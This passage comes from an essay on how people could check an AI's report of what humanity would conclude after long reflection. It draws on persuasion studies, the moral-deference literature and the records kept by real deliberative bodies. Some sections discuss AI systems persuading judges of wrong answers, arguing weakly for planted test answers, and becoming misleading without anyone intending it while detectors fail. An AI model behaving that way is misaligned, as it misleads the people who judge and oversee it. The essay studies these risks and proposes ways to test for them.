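Replacing the conversation with a written case for the answer isn't enough. In the 2025 study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect. The description would have to leave out advocacy altogether, which is difficult because someone has to choose what to include. A visitor from 1800 who sees only vaccination clinics will get a very different impression of the year 2000 from one who sees only music videos, though both see real things. The organizers could reduce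 this problem by letting the judge look at places and times chosen at random.

Even with a perfectly neutral description, the judge would reject some right answers because she didn't know the reasons for them. This is a serious problem for medium-distance wishes, which people accept only after long argument. Withholding the reasons works best for spotting catastrophes that need no explanation, such as a solar system full of paperclips.

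People might also judge more carefully if they had to defend their decision in public. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to an AI. In conversations where the AI followed the researchers' instructions, arguing against a theory had about three times as much effect on what people were willing to post as arguing for it, even though private beliefs moved by similar amounts. But if people hold back to protect their reputations, a judge might also hesitate to endorse a correct answer that would shock her contemporaries.

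### Planting wrong answers

None of these safeguards shows how often a judge accepts wrong answers. Organizers can measure this by giving her some, much as airport managers test screeners by sending fake weapons through the scanner. They need answers that they know to be right or wrong, so they could use real deliberations:

1. They collect results that the judges have not seen, such as how much a citizens' panel changed its view of nuclear power.
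2. For half of the cases, they replace the true result with a plausible false one.
3. The AI argues for every result it receives, true or false, as well as it can.
4. The judges accept or refuse each result without knowing which ones are false, and the organizers count how often they accept each kind.

Suppose the judges accept 12 of 40 false results, or 30%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be between about 18% and 45%. If the judges accept 90% of true results, their acceptance raises the probability that a result is true from 50% to between 67% and 83%. The organizers could then repeat the test with a delay, an opponent or a silent AI and see which change widens the gap between the two acceptance rates. They should tell the judges afterwards which results were false, as Costello and colleagues did with their participants.

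The AI may argue less well for planted answers than for its own mistakes. In one experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Judges would look excellent at rejecting planted answers from an AI like this because it would not really defend them, even though it would argue with full force for an honest mistake of its own.

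Planted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. The method did no better than chance on their own models, which had become misleading without anyone intending it. The bugs that Chandna and colleagues report make this result less certain too, but organizers should still include mistakes that AIs have actually made, not only ones that people have invented.

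The judges may also behave differently. Someone who knows that half the answers are false will be more suspicious than someone who expects them all to be true. A Last Judge makes only one real decision, so the organizers would have to disguise it as another test and connect the off switch only for the real case. Even then, the measured rates might not hold for conclusions that take centuries to reach.

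### Whether persuasion is just what reflection looks like

One could argue that persuasion does not always contaminate the judge's decision, since people who reflect well are often persuaded by new facts and arguments. CEV is itself defined partly by what people would want if they "knew more". A judge who could not be persuaded by any argument would reject most of the conclusions that people need an AI to find. The experiments partly support this view, because the AIs persuaded people mainly by giving them information, and arguing against conspiracy theories usually brought people closer to the truth.

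But the same evidence makes it hard to tell good persuasion from bad. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why people changed their minds more when they heard more claims. Each claim may have added a little support. A longer list may have been more likely to include an argument that mattered to a particular person. Or people may have treated the number of arguments as a sign that the case was strong. The first two look like reflection and the third like a shortcut, but the data fit all three.

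If a judge changes her mind when the AI talks quickly but not when it talks slowly, the speed may have overwhelmed her, or the slower AI may have told her fewer relevant facts. A better test than changing the AI's speed would be to give her the same facts and unlimited time to read them. She could also try to explain the case in her own words a month later and answer objections she hasn't heard before. If she can, she has probably understood the case, although people can also understand misleading arguments.

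Whether to believe the AI depends less on the judge's rationality than on whether the AI could have persuaded her of a wrong answer just as easily. Even a perfectly rational judge can reach false conclusions if an advocate shows her only the facts that favour one side. She can protect herself by asking how persuasive the AI would have been if it had argued the opposite.

Organizers can test this without knowing the right answer. They could divide similar judges into two groups and have the AI argue to one that people, on reflection, would wait to settle the galaxies, and to the other that they would settle them at once. If 85% of each group accept the conclusion they heard, a judge's acceptance is no evidence of which conclusion is right. If 85% accept waiting and only 30% accept settling at once, the case for waiting is more convincing to these people.

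The answer could be more convincing because the judges would reach it on reflection, or because it fits what they already believe. To tell which, the organizers could compare judges who started on opposite sides. If those who began in favour of settling also accept waiting far more often, their starting opinions on this question do not explain the result. A belief that both sides share could still explain it. In 1800, for example, most abolitionists shared their opponents' horror of interracial marriage.

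## Accepting a moral answer without being able to follow the reasons

A judge who can follow an argument can at least look for flaws in it. She would have to take the AI's word for conclusions at what Yudkowsky calls long distance, because she would not understand the reasons for them.

It is often sensible to take someone's word, as when a patient takes the tablets her doctor recommends without understanding the chemistry. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes a case that seems different. Someone wonders whether it is acceptable to eat meat. If she asks a friend whether animals can suffer and believes the answer, nobody objects. But if the friend just says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without hearing why, many philosophers think something has gone wrong. They call this moral deference. Most of them accept it in children, and in adults who have good reason to think their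 own judgement is badly biased. The puzzle is why it should seem odd for anyone else to defer to a reliable friend.

### What might be wrong with moral deference

Hills thinks the friend can pass on knowledge but usually not understanding. To understand why eating meat is wrong, you have to be able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, and reach the right conclusion about similar cases. These abilities take practice. Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth.

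Suppose someone accepts the AI's report that most reachable galaxies should stay unsettled for a thousand years. If she doesn't know why, she can't work out whether people may send robotic probes, or whether 900 years would be enough, and would have to ask the AI each time. This is a drawback, but it doesn't make the report any less likely to be true. Hills herself treats understanding as an ideal, but accepts that some people do better to find a good adviser and follow the advice.

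In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions correctly. He doubts that lack of understanding is the only problem with relying on it. One of his characters, Urkel, knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he looks up the basic judgements and derives the rest. Urkel can explain his views at length, yet he seems to lack something. Another character, Ursula, can't explain her views well, but we admire her because she reliably does the right thing and feels the right way about it. Howell concludes that deference is a problem because the resulting belief doesn't come from the person's character and may not fit with it. For example, the app might convince someone that she should give more to the needy without making her want to.

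Hills replies that the motivation may come later, and that a belief based on intuition can be just as isolated. Howell accepts that deferring may almost always be better than risking a serious wrong. Both describe what a person loses by deferring even when the answer is right.

Sarah McGrath's worry bears more directly on whether to believe the AI. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates her puzzle with Luc, who believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him. If Luc has doubts, he can look at a map or go there. McGrath suggests that moral questions have no such independent check, which makes it hard to establish who the moral experts are.

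### Two defences of deference

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that people rely on moral testimony all the time and are right to. A couple planning a wedding might ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents to pay more. The couple would benefit from a yes, so the friend is better placed to judge.

Sliwa explains the troubling cases differently. If a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child, it is shocking that he needs to ask, but he should still take the advice. Believing one friend about eating meat is unwise because thoughtful people disagree about it, and another friend might have said the opposite. It would be just as unwise to trust one art expert about a disputed Monet. Some people ask for advice only so they can blame the adviser later. Lewis (2020) replies that these explanations together don't cover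 every troubling case.

Even if Sliwa is right, her defence gives little support for accepting the AI's report. People would disagree about the galaxies, so they would need evidence that the AI is reliable on this kind of question, not just in general. A government might also use the report to avoid blame for an unpopular policy.

David Enoch's defence of moral deference starts from the risk of wronging other people. Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, quotes his main example. When a war breaks out, Enoch tends to think his country is in the right, and a few weeks later he is ashamed of it. His colleague Alon criticizes each war from the start, and Enoch always comes to agree. Now another war begins. It seems justified to Enoch, but Alon says it is wrong, and Enoch has the deciding vote on funding it.

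In *Moral Deference*, Enoch argues that people must minimize their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so they sometimes have a duty to defer. Suppose Enoch's first impressions are right 60% of the time and Alon's are right 90% of the time. Enoch has a 40% chance of voting wrongly if he votes on his own impression, compared with 10% if he follows Alon.

Enoch's argument is a good one for listening to a proven adviser, but the size of the mistakes matters too. Someone who makes 40 mistakes in 100 decisions and wrongs ten people each time wrongs 400. An AI that makes only five mistakes in 100 decisions but wrongs 1,000 people each time wrongs 5,000. An AI that advises everyone could easily make mistakes on that scale. The argument also depends on evidence that the adviser is right more often, and nobody has such evidence for conclusions that take centuries to reach.

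### How a novice might choose an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how laypeople should decide which of two rival experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- *Arguments.* A novice may not understand the evidence, but she can see which expert answers the other's objections. This is weak evidence if one of them is simply better at arguing. Howell's character Alastair defends his moral views brilliantly and makes his opponents look silly, but he made a subtle mistake somewhere and is wrong.
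- *Agreement from other experts.* She could ask other AIs, but they may share the same errors. No human has reflected for centuries and could give a second opinion.
- *Appraisals by experts on expertise, including credentials.* Medical schools can certify doctors. No institution can certify that someone knows what humanity would conclude after a thousand years, though auditors could certify that an AI's developers followed certain procedures.
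- *Interests and biases.* She can find out who built the AI, how they trained it and what they stand to gain. If the developer also sells rockets, a report in favour of settling the galaxies at once deserves extra suspicion.
- *Track record.* An AI can have one for short deliberations, but not for long ones.

Evidence about interests is probably the easiest to get, but it mostly gives reasons for distrust, since a developer with nothing to gain can still build an AI that is wrong. Goldman's list is also meant for choosing between rival experts, and the better one may still be too unreliable to act on.

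The philosopher Michael Cholbi adds a difficulty that he calls the credentials problem. To recognize a moral expert, you need to know that her past judgements were right, which seems to take moral expertise of your own. People who lack that expertise, and so need her help, would then be unable to identify her.

Howell discusses the same dilemma and thinks there are ways around it. If you are a good judge of honesty but a poor judge of fairness, you could test an adviser on questions about honesty and, if she does well, trust her about fairness. Or you could rely on other people's word that she is reliable, as we do with most scientists. Howell also points out that we can't demand proof that every source is reliable before we believe it, because the source of that proof would need the same proof, and so on forever. We believe strangers who give us directions, for example, without first asking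 for proof that they are reliable.

These replies work much better for human advisers than for the AI. An adviser's success on questions of honesty is evidence about its judgment of fairness only if the two take similar skills, and predicting long deliberations may take different skills from predicting short ones. Relying on other people's word about the AI helps only if the first person in the chain could judge it. We trust strangers about directions partly because we have a lifetime of experience with strangers and streets, and we have no such experience with the AI.

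### From "you would conclude it" to "do it"

The AI has one advantage over the friend who says that eating meat is wrong, because its report is a factual prediction, and scoring predictions of people's opinions takes no moral expertise.

Dowding thinks Enoch's example is really about a prediction as well. Enoch stipulates that Alon knows no facts about the war that Enoch doesn't. The evidence that Alon judges wars better is that Enoch later comes to agree with him. So according to Dowding, Enoch is relying on Alon, who doesn't get swept up in patriotic feeling, to predict what Enoch will think in a few weeks, rather than deferring to superior moral knowledge.

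Dowding adds that this trust is justified only if Enoch can eventually reach his own judgement without relying on Alon's. Enoch has done this after several wars, but nobody has ever reached a judgement through centuries of idealized reflection. Someone who trusts the AI must therefore rely on it for a judgement she will never make herself.

Even a perfect prediction of what someone would conclude after reflection doesn't by itself give her a reason to act on that conclusion. If a friend correctly predicts that ten years in a cult would make you admire its leader, you have no reason to admire him now. Enoch has a reason to act on his later opinion of the war because he thinks he judges wars better once the excitement has passed. Acting on the AI's report requires a similar premise, roughly that what people would conclude through this process is a better guide than what they think today.

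That premise is a value judgement, and if people accept it because the AI recommends it, they are again relying on moral deference. But they can also accept it because they understand it. Someone may be able to explain why more facts and more time usually improve a decision, and recognize cases where they don't. She would then rely on one premise she understands instead of hundreds of separate moral claims she doesn't. People can also debate this premise before they know the AI's answers.

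So the prediction helps with McGrath's and Cholbi's objections, at least for deliberations short enough to score, but it helps less with the other objections. Howell notes that deferring to yourself can seem just as odd as deferring to someone else. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to think his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe that it is. But it would be strange for him to adopt the view that abortion is wrong only because he learns that he used to hold it.

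How odd it seems to accept a moral answer without following the reasons also depends on whose values the adviser uses. If you ask a priest whether to lie to your parents, he may weigh your own commitment to honesty against your wish to honour them. Howell finds this only somewhat troubling. It is more troubling if you don't know which of your values the priest is using, and most troubling if you take on a value you didn't have before. The AI's report can resemble any of these cases. People who reflected for a week would still have mostly the values they started with, but after several centuries they might have new ones. Someone who accepted their conclusions today would then be accepting values foreign to her, even though the report is about people like her.

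Enoch suggests that our unease about relying on moral testimony may extend to any opaque evidence in moral matters, that is, evidence that shows something is wrong without showing what is wrong with it. A prediction from an unsurveyable computation is opaque in this way, even if everyone agrees that the prediction is factual.

### How good AI is at moral advice

Many people already ask language models for moral advice and like the answers. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people rated models' moral responses as more thoughtful or trustworthy than human ones. In one of these studies (Dillion and colleagues, 2025), a model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

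High ratings for its moral advice don't establish an AI's competence the way a medical licence establishes a doctor's. Medical examiners know which answers are right, but people who rate moral advice have no answer key, so their ratings show which advice seems better to them. Developers also train models on human approval, so a high rating may show only that this training worked.

Galatolo and colleagues tested the reasoning itself, in two steps. A model first had to turn an abstract value into a rule for a particular situation. For example, it had to say what the value of sanctity requires of a doctor whose terminally ill patient wants help to die. It then had to decide whether an action, such as giving that help, satisfied the rule. A second AI, trained on human judgements, graded the reasoning. These are the results for four of the 18 models:

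| Model | Deriving a rule from a value | Applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 80.4% | 98.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 70.1% | 96.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 47.2% | 89.7% |

All but one of the 18 models did better at applying rules than at deriving them. This matters for idealized reflection because, besides applying today's rules, people who reflected for centuries would have to work out what their values require in situations nobody has faced.

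The exact percentages are not very reliable, though. The AI that graded the reasoning matched human judgements only 75% of the time on each step. In another part of the study, the models themselves rated reasoning that the researchers supplied, and the best matched the human ratings 41.6% of the time for deriving rules and 70.7% for applying them. These two scores are not directly comparable, because random guessing would have scored about 20% on the first step, which had five possible ratings, and 50% on the second, which had two. The researchers also left out closed models and those built to reason at length, and all the models they tested are now old.

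A pool of eight people with graduate-level education set the standard for a correct answer. Their agreement with each other was about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high score therefore means that a few careful readers find a model's reasoning convincing. This is better evidence than popularity, but it still measures how good the reasoning looks to people today.

### What to do with an answer nobody can follow

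Someone can act on advice without believing it. Howell wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming any opinion about whether it looks best. He thinks this is fine for clothes but may be a problem in morality. Even so, a person who can't follow the AI's reasons has a third option besides believing its report or ignoring it, which is to act on the report without believing it.

She could defer to the AI. This makes most sense when she has to act quickly, has good reason to distrust her own judgement, and knows that the AI has done well on similar questions. Enoch's vote on the war meets all three conditions, but a decision about the next thousand years of space settlement meets at most the second, good reason to distrust her own judgement.

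She could combine the AI's report with what she already believes. Sliwa points out that if a trusted doctor told you to take a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, you shouldn't believe him, because you have other evidence about cyanide. The same reasoning applies to moral claims. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If someone starts out undecided about eating meat and the AI reports that people would conclude it is wrong, she should become 95% confident that they would. But if she starts out thinking there is only one chance in 1,000 that people would come to approve of torture for fun, and the AI reports that they would, she should still think there is less than a 2% chance that the report is right. This protects her from absurd answers, but it also means she will reject a correct answer if it is surprising enough.

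A third option is to treat the report as a reason to investigate. If the AI reports that people would come to care a great deal about insects, biologists could look harder for signs that insects feel pain. Their results would be useful even if the AI turned out to be wrong. This works best at medium distance, where people can understand the reasons after enough study and then no longer need to defer. At long distance, people may have nothing useful to investigate. Sliwa warns that further thought can also do harm, because someone who asked for advice to escape her own bias may use the extra time to talk herself out of following the advice.

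The last option is to let the AI forbid things but never command them. This goes further than Yudkowsky, who would trust distant warnings more than distant instructions, partly because instructions rule out more of the future. If people have 1,000 possible plans, forbidding one leaves them 999, while commanding one leaves them only that plan. CEV should therefore need less agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to steer away from a narrow set of futures than to steer into one.

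People who can't follow an AI's moral reasons can limit the damage from most of its mistakes by accepting only its prohibitions, not its commands. If the AI wrongly forbids one plan, they can usually find another that is nearly as good. But some prohibitions are disastrous, such as a ban on the only vaccine during an epidemic. Prohibitions can also add up. An AI that forbids 999 of 1,000 plans has in effect commanded the last one. People would need to limit how many prohibitions the AI may issue, or how many plans those prohibitions may rule out in total.

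The wording of an instruction doesn't show how much it rules out. "Leave most reachable galaxies unsettled for a thousand years" is worded as a simple prohibition, but it excludes every future in which people settle most of those galaxies sooner. By Yudkowsky's standard, it would need far more agreement than a ban on one expedition. Someone who wanted to let the AI issue only prohibitions could accept the ban on the expedition and still refuse the thousand-year wait.

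## What deliberative bodies leave on record, and what the record lets outsiders check

People who distrust a committee's conclusion can usually look up who sat on the committee, what it heard and why it decided as it did. An AI's report on idealized reflection describes a deliberation that nobody held, so no such records exist. Whether an AI could produce a substitute is a separate question. How much people lose without these records depends on what outsiders can learn from the ones real deliberative bodies leave.

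A full record would have eight parts:

- *Membership and selection.* Outsiders can look for conflicts of interest and missing groups, and they know whom to question.
- *Evidence heard.* They can find out whether the body overlooked a relevant study or witness.
- *Order of business.* They can ask whether members might have decided differently if they had taken the questions in another order.
- *Reasons.* They can test each step of the argument and work out what it implies for new cases.
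- *Votes.* They can tell a nearly unanimous decision from one that two absences could have reversed.
- *Dissents.* They can read the case against the decision from people who heard the same evidence.
- *Minutes or transcripts.* They can compare the official reasons with what members said at the time.
- *Responses to objections.* They can see which objections the body answered and which it ignored.

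Few bodies publish all eight.

### The Warnock Committee

In 1982, four years after the first birth through in vitro fertilisation, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policy on fertility treatment and embryo research. The resulting *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health & Social Security, 1984) gives the names and occupations of all 16 members, who included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. An appendix lists the organizations that submitted evidence and gives the number of letters and submissions from the public, which was 695. The committee admits that it heard from fewer minority groups than it had wanted.

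Many people wanted the committee to say when human life begins. The members thought this mixed facts with moral judgements, so they asked instead how it is right to treat an embryo. They set out the case against research, that an embryo is human, could become a person and cannot consent. They also set out two versions of the case for it. In one, an embryo is a collection of cells that deserves no special protection. In the other, which they found more common, it deserves some respect, but people may weigh this against medical benefits. The majority concluded that the law should give embryos some protection but let scientists study them under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation.

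Readers can see how the committee arrived at the 14-day limit. Someone who thinks only pain matters could set the limit at 22 or 23 days, when the nervous system starts to form, minus a few days for safety. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days and the British Medical Association 14. Other groups would have stopped research when the embryo begins to implant in the womb, around day six. The committee based its limit on the primitive streak, a ridge of cells that appears at about day 15, because it marks the start of the embryo's individual development. Before then, one embryo can still become twins. The members conceded that no stage is biologically decisive, but thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

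Readers who don't think twinning matters therefore know which step to reject, and those who accept the reasoning can apply it to new cases. For example, they could work out for themselves the committee's view that time in a freezer should not count towards the 14 days, because a frozen embryo doesn't develop.

Footnotes name the members who disagreed. Three opposed all research on embryos. Four more accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. The signatures imply that the committee voted 13 to 3 to allow some research and 9 to 7 to allow creating embryos for it. The report describes both groups as "a majority", so without the signatures readers would not know how much less support the second recommendation had.

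The three who opposed all research also predicted that doctors would produce more embryos than patients needed, so that "spare" would become a euphemism, and that the time limit would erode. Outsiders can check these predictions. Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into law in 1990, and it was still in force thirty years later, so it lasted longer than the three had feared. This doesn't affect their main objection, that destroying an embryo is wrong whatever the consequences.

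People outside the committee can also quote its published reasons. Hansard (1984), the record of debates in the British Parliament, includes a petition from 258 people in Kent who quoted the committee's statement that the embryo's status is "a matter of fundamental principle". The report also names the committee's members, so journalists could still question Warnock about it decades later, as BioNews did in *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule*.

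### The Irish Citizens' Assembly

In 1983 Irish voters amended their constitution to recognize the right to life of the unborn, with due regard to the mother's equal right (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). In 2016 the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, asked a Citizens' Assembly to reconsider this Eighth Amendment. The members were ninety-nine citizens "randomly chosen from the population" (Oireachtas, 2017), and Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, chaired the meetings. Over about six months, members heard from medical, legal and ethical experts and from advocates on both sides. The assembly also received about 13,000 written submissions and published most of them online. It broadcast its main sessions, but members' discussions at their tables were private.

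In February 2018 the assembly disclosed that a recruiter for its polling company had selected seven replacement members through personal contacts. All seven joined after the votes on abortion, so they could not have affected the results. The assembly could establish this only because it had recorded when and how each member joined.

Members voted in stages. The Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 1* asked whether to retain the amendment in full, and a majority yes would have ended the process. More than 87% said no, according to South East Radio's *Citizens Assembly Recommends 8th Amendment Referendum*. Members then chose between two ways of replacing it, and TheJournal.ie reports that 57% wanted the constitution to leave the details to parliament. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) published a transcript of the final weekend that includes about twenty pages of members' questions and comments on the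 draft of the third ballot, so anyone who suspects that the wording shaped the result can read how members changed it.

Outsiders can also use the numbers to estimate how much the results depended on who was chosen. Hot Press' *Citizens Assembly delivers verdict on 8th* reports that 88 members voted. If they were a random sample, the 57% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so another assembly that heard the same evidence might well have preferred the other option. The 87% has a margin of about 7 points, so another assembly would almost certainly have agreed on that question.

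But the ballot was secret, so nobody can ask a particular member why she was in the minority. Laffoy said her report would include "dissenting voices", according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion*. Readers learn less from this than from a signed dissent, because somebody else decides how to summarize the minority's views. Laffoy herself could be questioned, and in September 2017 she appeared before a committee of the Oireachtas (2017) to explain how the assembly had worked.

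In May 2018, 66.4% of voters in a referendum agreed to replace the amendment with a clause that let parliament regulate abortion. The public voted in the same direction as the assembly, but by a smaller majority than the assembly's 87%. The two figures are hard to compare, since some assembly members who voted against keeping the amendment in full may have wanted only small changes. The referendum shows that a large majority of voters accepted a similar proposal, but not whether either group was right about abortion.

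### Courts that publish dissents and courts that don't

In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4, in *Bowers v. Hardwick*, that Georgia could make gay sex a crime. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that a majority's traditional disapproval of a practice is not a sufficient reason to ban it. In *Lawrence v. Texas*, in 2003, the court overruled *Bowers*, and the majority quoted Stevens and wrote that his analysis should have decided the earlier case. The judges could read the rejected argument rather than reconstruct it, because it had been in the law reports for 17 years.

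A published dissent makes it easier to correct a decision if the majority was wrong. That doesn't mean dissents are usually right. Later judges ignore most of them, and lawyers remember the few that won. A later court can also make a mistake by adopting one.

The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes a single judgment, and its judges must keep their deliberations secret. Defenders of this rule point out that national governments nominate the judges for renewable six-year terms, so a judge who publicly voted against her own government might not be reappointed. The secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell a unanimous decision from a narrow one or read the minority's reasons. In many cases they can still compare the judgment with the opinion of an advocate general, an adviser who publishes a recommended answer before the judges decide.

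Even courts that publish dissents may have more disagreement than outsiders can see. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, cites research on the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, when the dissent rate was about 40% in the justices' private votes but only 9% in their official decisions.

### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Its authors send drafts to outside experts and to governments, answer each comment in writing, and publish the comments and answers. The panel counted 78,007 comments for its 2021 report on the physical science. Reviewers can look up whether the authors accepted their point and, if not, why.

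These files can help to locate an error. The IPCC's 2007 report claimed that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and in 2010 the IPCC admitted that the claim was poorly substantiated. The claim came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. The published comments show that reviewers had questioned the passage before publication and that the Japanese government had asked how certain the claim was. Reviewers had therefore found the problem, but the authors had not dealt with it. Choosing reviewers who knew nothing about glaciers would have been a different fault and needed a different remedy. An independent panel later recommended that the IPCC's review editors make sure authors respond properly to comments.

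Governments also approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present to check that it stays consistent with the full report. In 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Readers could discover this by comparing the summary with the longer report, which kept the scientists' material. Since the governments decide by consensus, there is no vote count, and readers can't tell from the summary how much a sentence was disputed.

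### How publicity changed the Federal Reserve's debates

People may speak differently if they know others will read what they said. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993 most members learned the staff had kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts and, a little later, to publish new ones with a five-year delay.

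Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Open Market Committee, had told Congress that publishing the committee's transcripts would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test this because the members had not expected publication, and many served both before and after it began.

The transcripts confirm that formal votes understate disagreement. Meade examined meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that voting members spoke against Greenspan's interest-rate proposals 11.8% of the time, while the official dissent rate was 7.5%. Her original article gave the first figure as 28%, and she published a corrected table after two other economists pointed out the error.

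Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used 72 meetings from the same years to compare how often members voiced disagreement with Greenspan before and after 1993. They found that members became less likely to do so once they knew the public would read the transcripts. Their explanation is that members worried open dissent would hurt their reputations. A simple comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in the economy that left less to argue about.

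In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to separate two effects of publicity. Members may prepare better because outsiders will judge them (discipline), and they may avoid standing out (conformity). Both effects should be stronger among newcomers, whose reputations are less established. The researchers therefore compared newcomers with veterans among the 19 people who were members in late 1993, using the four years before the change and the four years after it. This comparison cancels out anything that affected everyone at a meeting, such as a recession.

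They also split each meeting in two. Members first report on the economy, largely from material they have prepared. Then the chairman proposes a policy and the others respond. A computer program sorted the words of each speech into topics, so the researchers could measure who raised which subjects. These are the changes in the second part of the meeting, as percentages of the average before the change:

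| Measure | All members | Newcomers compared with colleagues who had 20 more years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |

So members spoke at greater length but conversed less, much as Greenspan had feared. Newcomers also kept to fewer topics in this part of the meeting and used less dissenting language. But in the first part they cited more figures than before, relative to veterans, and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests they had prepared more thoroughly. Their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, also took up their topics more often. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

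This is careful work, but a committee can take up a newcomer's topic without making a better decision. The Federal Reserve also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed short interjections and exaggerated the fall in statements in the first column. When the researchers compared newcomers and veterans on Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

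Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, asked whether publicity led to better recommendations. They built a mathematical model of members who want to set the right policy and also to look competent and unbiased, and fitted it to meetings from 1970 to 2008. They estimate that publicity reduced dissent on average but made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, partly because members hid their biases to protect their reputations. Recommendations improved in recessions but got worse in booms. "Right" here means looser policy when the model classifies the economy as in recession and tighter policy when it classifies it as booming, so the result depends on the accuracy of that classification.

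Someone who reads a calm, nearly unanimous transcript therefore can't infer that members agreed, or that they decided badly because nobody objected.

### The case for secrecy

The political theorist Jon Elster compared two constitutional conventions in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000). The delegates who wrote the US constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 met behind closed doors, while the French assembly of 1789 to 1791 debated in front of crowds, who sometimes threatened members. Elster argues that an audience makes speakers present their own interests as the common good, and that this can improve their proposals, because one that plainly serves only the speaker is hard to defend that way, but an audience also makes it embarrassing to back down.

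James Madison, who took the fullest notes at the Constitutional Convention, later said that it met in secret so that delegates could change their minds. If they had committed themselves in public, he said, they would have felt obliged to defend their first opinions. He thought the convention would never have agreed on a constitution if it had debated in public.

This is a serious argument for anyone interested in reflection, since changing one's mind is most of the point. But secrecy also made bargaining easier in Philadelphia, including bargains that protected slavery, which some delegates might have found harder to defend in public. Two conventions are also too few to isolate the effect of publicity, particularly since one took place during a revolution.

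Deliberative bodies can try to get some of the benefits of both privacy and openness. Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly discussed abortion privately at their tables and voted on published questions. Other bodies delay publication. The Federal Reserve waits five years to release transcripts of its policy meetings, and Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention appeared in 1840, when every delegate was dead. A long delay protects people who speak frankly, but it also means nobody can use the record to question them or correct the decision before it takes effect.

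### What even a full record cannot establish

The reasons a body publishes may not be the ones that moved its members. Meade suggests that some members of the Federal Reserve's committee voted with Greenspan because frequent dissents might weaken the institution, or because he had to defend the decision before Congress. An official explanation of an interest rate would not normally mention either reason. The Warnock Committee was unusually open about this problem. Its members wrote that they had begun with very different feelings, which changed as they worked, and that they chose to base their report on arguments instead. Readers can assess the arguments, but they cannot tell whether a member adopted one because it convinced her or because it supported what she already felt.

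Some important conversations also leave no record. Hansen and colleagues quote a former governor who said that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the final decision follows the chair's preferred policy almost one for one, while other members' preferences have little effect. Twelve recorded votes may therefore reflect far fewer than twelve independent judgements. People who keep a record can also change it later. Madison revised his notes for decades, and historians still argue about how much he altered.

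If a record is complete and honest, outsiders can confirm that the members heard the evidence, answered the objections and counted the votes properly. They still can't conclude that the decision was correct. A conscientious committee in 1800 could have kept complete and honest minutes of its reasons for denying women the vote. Outsiders also can't tell from the minutes whether a fair procedure gives a decision authority even when the decision is wrong.

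The record does let outsiders keep testing the decision after the body has dissolved. If biologists discovered that embryos can feel pain at ten days, readers of the Warnock report would know which paragraphs no longer held. The argument that research is harmless as long as the embryo feels nothing would no longer support a limit of 14 days. The committee's own argument from the primitive streak would still stand, but people would have a strong new reason to doubt that it is enough. The three members who opposed all research would not need to revise their argument. By contrast, if astronomers discovered something relevant to the unsettled galaxies, people who had only the AI's figure of 80% could not tell whether it depended on the old astronomy.

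## Whether an AI could leave a comparable record

An AI could easily write something that looks like a committee's report on the galaxies. It could name 16 simulated members, summarize the evidence they heard, and print a vote of 13 to 3 with a signed dissent. Readers would still have to find out whether the AI's answer of 80% came from these members' discussions, or whether the AI reached it some other way and wrote the report to fit.

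### The AI's version of each part

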